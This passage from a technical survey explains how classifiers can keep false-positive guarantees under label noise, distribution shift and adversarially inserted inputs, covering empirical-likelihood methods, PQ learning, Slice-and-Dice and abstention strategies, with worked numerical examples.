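*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (March 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the log of the density ratio between two classes is a constant plus a weighted sum of features that the user chooses. The distribution of the unsafe cases may otherwise take any form. The two normal curves satisfy this assumption, because the log of their ratio is 2x − 2. If one curve were wider, the user would have to include x² as a feature.

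The assumption rules out the second explanation above. If one unsafe case in twenty looks safe, the likelihood ratio levels off at 20 as the score rises, and no function of the form exp(γ + βx) does that. Under some further conditions, such as no redundant features, only one combination of noise rates and class distributions then fits the records. This result depends on assuming that there are no disguised unsafe cases.

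To fit the model, the method treats the true labels as missing data. It starts from a guess, estimates the probability that each case is really safe, and uses those probabilities to update the noise rates, the class shares and a weighted logistic regression. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. The result may be only a local optimum, so the researchers recommend trying several starting points. Finally, the method sets the threshold at which the estimated false-positive rate equals α.

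The guarantee is that the true rate exceeds α by at most an amount proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. It has no tolerance δ, and it allows the kind of slack that Rigollet and Tong criticized. The table shows averages over 500 runs with a 5% limit, 5,000 records in each group and 5% of each group mislabeled. The density-ratio assumption holds for the normal data but not for the t-distributed data, which have slightly heavier tails.

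| Method | False-positive rate, normal data | Safe cases rejected, normal data | False-positive rate, t data | Safe cases rejected, t data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, ignoring noise | 1.7% | 45.9% | 1.9% | 51.4% |
| Adjusted umbrella, noise known | 3.9% | 31.9% | 3.9% | 36.9% |
| Empirical likelihood | 5.0% | 27.8% | 6.0% | 28.3% |

The new method approves the most safe cases without knowing the noise rates, but its error rates are slightly raised. They are too high for a user with a fixed 5% limit, because even an average of exactly 5% implies that roughly half the runs exceed it, though the researchers describe the rates as well within acceptable limits. With the t data, the average error rate barely fell as the sample grew, from 6.2% with 1,000 records in each group to 6.0% with 5,000.

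The comparison also includes the adjusted umbrella algorithm with bounds on the noise, which did no better than ignoring the noise. But the formulas printed for those bounds always give m0 = 1 and m1 = 0, which means no correction. The result is therefore not evidence against useful bounds, such as the 3% that worked in the earlier simulation.

A stricter option is to feed the estimated noise rates into the adjusted umbrella algorithm. With a 5% limit and a 5% tolerance, this broke the limit in 4.2% to 5.8% of runs on normal data. On the t data, which have 15 degrees of freedom, with 5% of each group mislabeled, it broke the limit in 13.2% of runs with 1,000 records in each group, 20.4% with 2,000 and 39.4% with 5,000. The t data look almost normal, so a user would struggle to notice that the normality assumption fails.

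The empirical-likelihood method also handles more than two classes, where ignoring label noise is not reliably cautious. In one three-class simulation with error limits of 10% and 12%, a method that ignored the noise stayed well under the 10% limit but exceeded the 12% limit by about four percentage points. The empirical-likelihood method stayed within the 12% limit and exceeded the 10% limit by less than one point.

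### Rechecking some of the labels

A user can also train the scores on the unreliable records and recheck the labels of only the cases that set the threshold, because class-conditional noise doesn't change the ranking of cases. The original umbrella algorithm then applies, and it needs as many verified unsafe cases as it would with clean data.

Suppose 10% of the recorded-unsafe cases in the two-curve example are really safe, and all the recorded-safe cases are labeled correctly. The user rechecks 200 recorded-unsafe cases and finds that 180 are unsafe and 20 are safe. They can calibrate on the 180, or they can use the 20 mistakes to compute a lower bound on the share of wrong labels among recorded-unsafe cases and run the adjusted algorithm on all the unchecked records. The lower bound is about 6.7% with 95% confidence.

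| Repair | Typical false-positive rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 39% |
| Calibrate on the 180 verified unsafe cases | 2.0% | 48% |
| Adjusted algorithm with the 6.7% bound | 3.2% | 56% |
| Adjusted algorithm with the noise known | 5.0% | 64% |

These figures assume a 5% limit and, except for the second row, an unlimited supply of unchecked records. The bound recovers more approvals than direct calibration because it uses thousands of unchecked records to help set the threshold. But it also assumes that safe cases wrongly recorded as unsafe are typical of safe cases.

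### Errors that depend on the case

That condition is plausible when the mixing has a physical cause. Blanchard and colleagues worked on detectors that distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Even a strong gamma-ray source comes with some background neutrons, and a neutron source also emits gamma rays, so neither sample is pure. A background neutron probably looks much like any other.

Human inspectors are more likely to misjudge cases that look like the other class. Suppose they record the lowest-scoring safe cases as unsafe, so that again 10% of the recorded-unsafe cases are really safe, and half of all cases are unsafe. The rule rejects all these mislabeled cases, so they don't inflate F, but the formula subtracts for them anyway. With a 5% limit, unlimited data and an exactly known noise rate, the adjusted algorithm has a true false-positive rate of 15.5%. Ignoring the noise gives 5.6%,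 so the correction does far more harm here than the label errors. Calibrating on verified unsafe cases still keeps to the limit, because it doesn't matter which safe cases the recheck removes.

These corrections also can't find unsafe cases that inspectors consistently record as safe because they look safe. Rechecking the cases recorded as unsafe doesn't help, since the missed ones were recorded as safe. The user would have to recheck a random sample of all cases, which takes far more work when unsafe cases are rare.

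Both noise-adjusted methods assume that labeling errors depend only on the true class, and both papers leave errors that also depend on a case's features to future work. Their experiments don't test such errors, because the researchers added the wrong labels at random within each class. Blanchard and colleagues also exclude errors that an adversary chooses.

Rechecking randomly chosen labels restores the guarantee whatever caused the original errors, but only if the new labels are right. That is unlikely if they come from a source that tends to make the same mistakes as the original.

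## Do the promises still hold when the inputs change?

Correct labels support a guarantee only for cases like the labeled ones. If a plant switches to a new feedstock or a new operator, it will apply the rule to cases unlike those in its records. Three kinds of change affect the guarantee differently. The proportions of the classes may change while the cases within each class look the same as before (label shift). The inputs may change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same (covariate shift). Or an adversary may choose inputs to make the rule fail.

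### When only the class shares change

A false-positive rate doesn't depend on the class shares, so a limit on it still holds when only those shares change. Rava and Gang state that both limits of their two-threshold rule hold for any new mix of classes, provided the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the umbrella algorithm.

Limiting the share of unsafe cases that are approved doesn't fix the share of approved cases that are unsafe, which is often what a user sees. With the two normal curves and a 5% limit, about 7% of approved cases are unsafe if the classes are equally common. If nine in ten cases are unsafe, 41% of approved cases are unsafe, although the rule still approves only 5% of unsafe cases.

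A joint bound, as in reliable learning, can fail when unsafe cases become more common. A rule that approves everything meets a joint bound of 0.1% when 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, but if that share rises to 1 in 10, 10% of its decisions are false positives, 100 times the bound.

### Certificates that hold for every input

If the class contains the correct rule, every approval from the closure algorithm is right, and so is every label from the consistent selective strategy. This holds wherever the cases come from, even if an adversary who knows everything about the method chooses them.

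In the reactor example, the hottest safe run was at 77 degrees and the next unsafe one was at 85. Suppose the true upper limit is 78 degrees, and a new operator runs the plant only between 78 and 81. The closure algorithm rejects all these runs, and the selective strategy abstains on all of them. A learner that had put its boundary halfway across the gap, at 81, would approve them all, even though they are all unsafe.

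When the inputs change, the closure can lose only coverage. After 99 safe runs, it misses 2% of safe cases on average, but only if new runs resemble the old ones. If no set of safe cases is more than five times as common among the new ones as among the old, it misses at most 10% on average. Without such a limit, the average can reach 100%. For a reliable learner, the change can multiply the probability of a false positive by the same factor.

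The certificate requires the class to contain a rule that is also correct on the new inputs, and old data can't confirm that. Suppose the plant's old controller never ran in the dangerous band from 69 to 71 degrees, so an interval fits every past run perfectly. A new controller allows 70 degrees, and the closure algorithm approves it. Pointwise-competitive classifiers, which copy the most accurate rule in the class, have a similar weakness, because the rule that was most accurate on the old inputs may do badly on the new ones.

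### When the unsafe cases look different

The umbrella algorithm sets its threshold from the highest scores in a sample of unsafe cases. If later unsafe cases score higher, more of them pass. The table shows how such a shift affects thresholds that exactly meet their limits when unsafe scores follow N(0,1).

| New distribution of unsafe scores | True rate under a 5% limit | True rate under a 0.1% limit |
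|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 0.1% |
| Mean rises to 0.5 | 12.6% | 0.5% |
| Mean rises to 1 | 26% | 1.8% |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 13.6% | 2.0% |
| Mean falls to −1 | 0.4% | 0.002% |

The error rate exceeds a strict limit by a larger factor than a loose one, because a strict limit depends on the far tail of the distribution. A rise of 1 in the mean multiplies a 5% rate by about 5 and a 0.1% rate by about 18. An adversary who can choose among unsafe cases would pick only those above the threshold, which makes the rate 100%.

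A classifier can exceed its error limit on new inputs even if the true rule stays the same. Suppose unsafe runs are spread evenly from 82 to 102 degrees. A classifier that approves everything up to 83 degrees approves 5% of them, which meets a 5% limit. If operators later keep below 83 degrees, the only unsafe runs left are between 82 and 83, and the classifier approves them all.

Changes in the safe class do less harm because they don't affect the false-positive rate. If the safe mean falls from 2 to 1.5, the approval rate under the 5% limit drops from 64% to 44%. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) studies this case. Its learner has many unsafe cases, a few safe cases from the new population (the target) and more safe cases from a related one (the source). It first finds the rules within the limit that do nearly as well as possible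 on the target data, then picks the one that does best on the source data. Source data therefore reduces the number of safe cases rejected when it is relevant and does little harm when it isn't. The false-positive rate may exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the number of unsafe cases grows.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where both classes change. A rule that meets the limit on the source may then break it on the target. The source limit that corresponds to the desired target limit isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it from labelled target cases. It looks for the strictest source limit, no lower than the target limit, that still admits a rule that looks good on the target. It then discards the rules that break this source limit, which may include some that met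 the target limit only by luck.

One test of the method used weather records, with source and target data from different locations. The error to limit was predicting heavy rain on an ordinary day, so ordinary days correspond to the unsafe cases. With a 10% limit and only 40 target cases per class, the method kept this error close to the limit, while training on the target data alone exceeded it by more. The method does not strictly guarantee the limit, because its theorem allows the error to exceed it by some slack. The theorem applies only if the slack is below 7/16 of the limit, which for a 10% limit and 95% confidence requires more than 21,000 unsafe target cases, even with the most favourable constants.

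A user who needs a strict limit can train the scores on source data and run the umbrella algorithm's calibration step on the 40 target cases, which are enough for a 10% limit with a 5% tolerance. The resulting rule is cautious, and on the two normal curves its approval rate is typically 45%, compared with 76% for the ideal rule.

Without labelled target cases, a user cannot be sure that the calibration carries over. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* gives some evidence about how often it does.

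The 2026 paper tests monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail, with targets for the maximum rate of false alarms and the minimum share of failures caught in time. On tasks not used in calibration, its calibration method met its targets in far more runs than two other methods did. This result comes from 14 runs on one family of tasks, and no theorem covers the new tasks.

### Learning with unlabelled cases from the new population

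Often the new cases are available before anyone has labelled them. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proposed PQ learning for this situation. The learner gets labelled cases from a training distribution P and unlabelled cases from a new distribution Q. A single rule in the class labels both correctly, but P and Q may otherwise differ in any way. The learner returns a classifier that may abstain, and with high probability it must meet two conditions:

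- it mislabels at most a share ε of the cases from Q;
- it abstains on at most a share ε of the cases from P.

The second condition refers to the old distribution because no learner could be guaranteed to answer often on the new one, which might have nothing in common with the training data. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the abstention rate on Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases.

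In the poisoned-bottle problem, unlabelled cases help the learner choose where to abstain. Suppose there are a million bottles, all equally likely under P, and the learner has seen 1,000 safe ones. Under Q, half of the cases are one particular bottle that the learner has never seen labelled, and the rest are spread as before. The unlabelled sample reveals that this bottle is common, so the learner abstains on it and approves all the others. It abstains on one case in a million under P, and its error under Q is at most one in two million.

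The learner has to see a sample from Q before it fixes its classifier. An adversary who picks the inputs afterwards can send the poisoned bottle every time. Like any limit on total error, the first condition barely constrains the false-positive rate if unsafe cases are rare under Q.

### Why PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning

Goldwasser and co-authors gave an algorithm that has to find the rule with the fewest errors on arbitrary labels, which is as hard as agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, needs only a reliable learner.

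1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled cases from P.
2. Separate the cases it approves from those it rejects.
3. For the approved group, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of cases from P with their true labels, and half consists of cases from Q, all labelled "unsafe".
4. On this data set, run a reliable learner that must make almost no false negatives. Abstain on every case that the resulting rule rejects.
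5. Repeat with the remaining cases from Q until the learner finds almost nothing more to reject.
6. Treat the rejected group in the same way, with the classes swapped.

The method works because the correct rule makes no false negatives on the artificial data. It rejects only unsafe cases, including every unsafe case from Q that the first classifier approved. The reliable learner must reject nearly as many of the cases labelled "unsafe" as the correct rule does, so it keeps rejecting cases while many wrongly approved ones remain. Each round rejects few cases from P, because the learner almost never rejects a safe case and the first classifier approved few unsafe ones.

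The slicing in step 2 is necessary. Suppose the class contains the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre, and the training cases lie at a point u and its mirror image −u. Cases from Q also appear at v and −v, whose labels the training data don't determine. The learner should abstain on v and −v but not on u and −u. No line through the centre can separate u and −u from v and −v, because every such line puts the two points of each pair on opposite sides. The approved group contains only one point of each pair, and a line through the centre can separate those two points.

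A user who cares only about avoiding false positives can skip step 6 and treat every abstention as a rejection. But a tolerance of 1% in one group may require about 920 repeated rounds, each with a reliable learner accurate to about 0.0005%.

The reduction in the other direction starts from a reliable learning problem with arbitrary labels. It gives a PQ learner the unsafe examples as labelled data from P, and the safe examples, without their labels, as data from Q. The best rule without false positives labels all the unsafe examples correctly, so it can serve as the true rule. The final classifier rejects whatever the PQ learner labels unsafe and approves everything else, including the cases on which the learner abstains. Approving those cases lets through few unsafe ones, because P contains only unsafe cases and the learner abstains on few cases from P. The learner also makes few errors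 on Q, so the classifier rejects few safe cases that the best rule would approve.

The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Checklists are easy to learn from ordinary data but probably hard to PQ learn, for the same reason they are hard to learn reliably. Parity functions are easy to PQ learn. Kalai and Kanade's learner abstains on a case unless its label follows from the training labels by linear algebra. This is the consistent selective strategy again, so it never errs on any input and doesn't need the unlabelled cases. With 100 features and 9,999 examples, it abstains on at most 1% of cases from P on average.

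### Faster algorithms for known training distributions

The hardness results apply when the training distribution P can be anything. Recent algorithms avoid them by requiring P to have a known form, such as a normal distribution, while still allowing any test distribution Q. They rely on sandwiching polynomials, a pair in which one polynomial is never above the true rule, the other is never below it, and the average gap between them under P is small. Both bounds hold at every input, so the learner can also use them on inputs from Q.

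The running time grows roughly as the number of features raised to the degree of these polynomials. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) lowered the degree from exponential in k to about k⁵ for rules that combine k halfspaces under a normal distribution. For three halfspaces, k⁵ is 243 before any constants, so the algorithms are efficient in theory but not in practice.

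Earlier PQ algorithms required the average squared gap to be small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small average gap is enough, resolving a question that Klivans and colleagues had listed as open. The algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. Among cases with the same predicted label, it then searches for a polynomial whose average is much higher on the new cases than on the training cases. It abstains on the cases where the polynomial is largest, since new cases far outnumber training cases there, and repeats until no such polynomial remains.

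| Class | Training distribution | Time in 2026 | Time before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare a quadratic polynomial with zero | uniform over d yes-or-no features | polynomial in d | 2^O(d) |
| Rules that compare a polynomial of fixed degree with zero | standard normal | polynomial in d | exponential in a power of d |
| Combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave, in standardized form | polynomial in d | no algorithm |
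| DNF formulas of size s | uniform over d yes-or-no features | d^O(log² s) | about d^√s |

These times are for a fixed error and a fixed abstention rate. If we ignore the hidden constants, the new exponent for DNF formulas is lower only when s is in the thousands or more.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cover the case in which no rule is perfect. Suppose the best rule for both populations together errs on 0.1% of cases in each, and the user lets the learner abstain on 5% of training cases. The bound on the error under Q is then up to 4.1% plus ε, because it divides the training errors by the abstention rate. Goldwasser and co-authors showed that some such loss is unavoidable. In some problems, either the error or the abstention rate must be at least proportional to the square root of the training error, and the square root of 0.1% is about 3.2%.

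### An adversary who inserts cases into a stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* drops the requirement to see the new inputs in advance. Cases arrive one at a time from a fixed distribution, but in any round an adversary may insert a case of its choice. The learner labels each case or abstains, then sees the correct label. A single rule in the class determines all the correct labels, including those of the inserted cases. The learner is penalized for every wrong label and for every abstention on a case from the distribution, but not for abstaining on an inserted case. It does not know which cases were inserted.

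When the task is to learn a single threshold, an adversary can force a learner that must always answer to make a number of mistakes proportional to the length of the stream. It does this by repeatedly inserting cases in the gap where the threshold could still lie. The consistent selective strategy makes no mistakes and abstains on at most about 2 log T natural cases in T rounds, which is about 18 when T is 10,000. Inserted cases with correct labels only narrow the gap, so they can't make the learner abstain more often on natural cases.

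For other classes, the bound on abstentions is the star number times log T. If the star number is infinite, as it is for intervals, the strategy may abstain on a constant share of natural cases.

The learner can avoid this by risking a few mistakes. It gives a case the label of its two nearest neighbours if they agree, and otherwise abstains. If the safe set consists of k intervals, each mistake reveals an interval or a gap that the learner didn't know about, so it makes at most 2k mistakes, and its abstentions grow only with log T. With one interval, it makes at most one mistake, when the first safe case turns up between two unsafe ones. That mistake is a false negative, so it doesn't matter to a user who fears only false positives. With two intervals, the learner would approve 70 degrees after safe runs at 64 and 77, and would discover the dangerous band between them only after the reactor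 had run in it.

The paper also gives an algorithm for any class of VC dimension d, but it must know the distribution of natural cases exactly. For each possible label of a new case, the algorithm computes the chance that the rules consistent with the labels so far could label a few random cases in every possible way. If that chance would stay high with either label, the algorithm abstains, which rarely happens with natural cases. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the chance higher, so a mistake cuts the chance by at least 40%. Over T rounds, the algorithm makes at most about d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions on natural cases in expectation. For lines in the plane and 10,000 rounds, this means about 90 mistakes and 18 abstentions on natural cases, however many cases the adversary inserts. The algorithm doesn't need the labels of cases on which it abstains, which helps if the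 only way to learn a label is to run the reactor.

If the distribution is unknown, the paper gives guarantees only for classes of VC dimension one and for boxes. For these, the number of mistakes and abstentions over T rounds grows roughly as √(T log T), or about 300 in 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

All these bounds count false positives and false negatives together, and an adversary can try to make every mistake a false positive. In the poisoned-bottle problem, a learner that approves every bottle until it finds out which one is poisoned makes only one mistake, approving the poisoned bottle, no matter how long the stream is.
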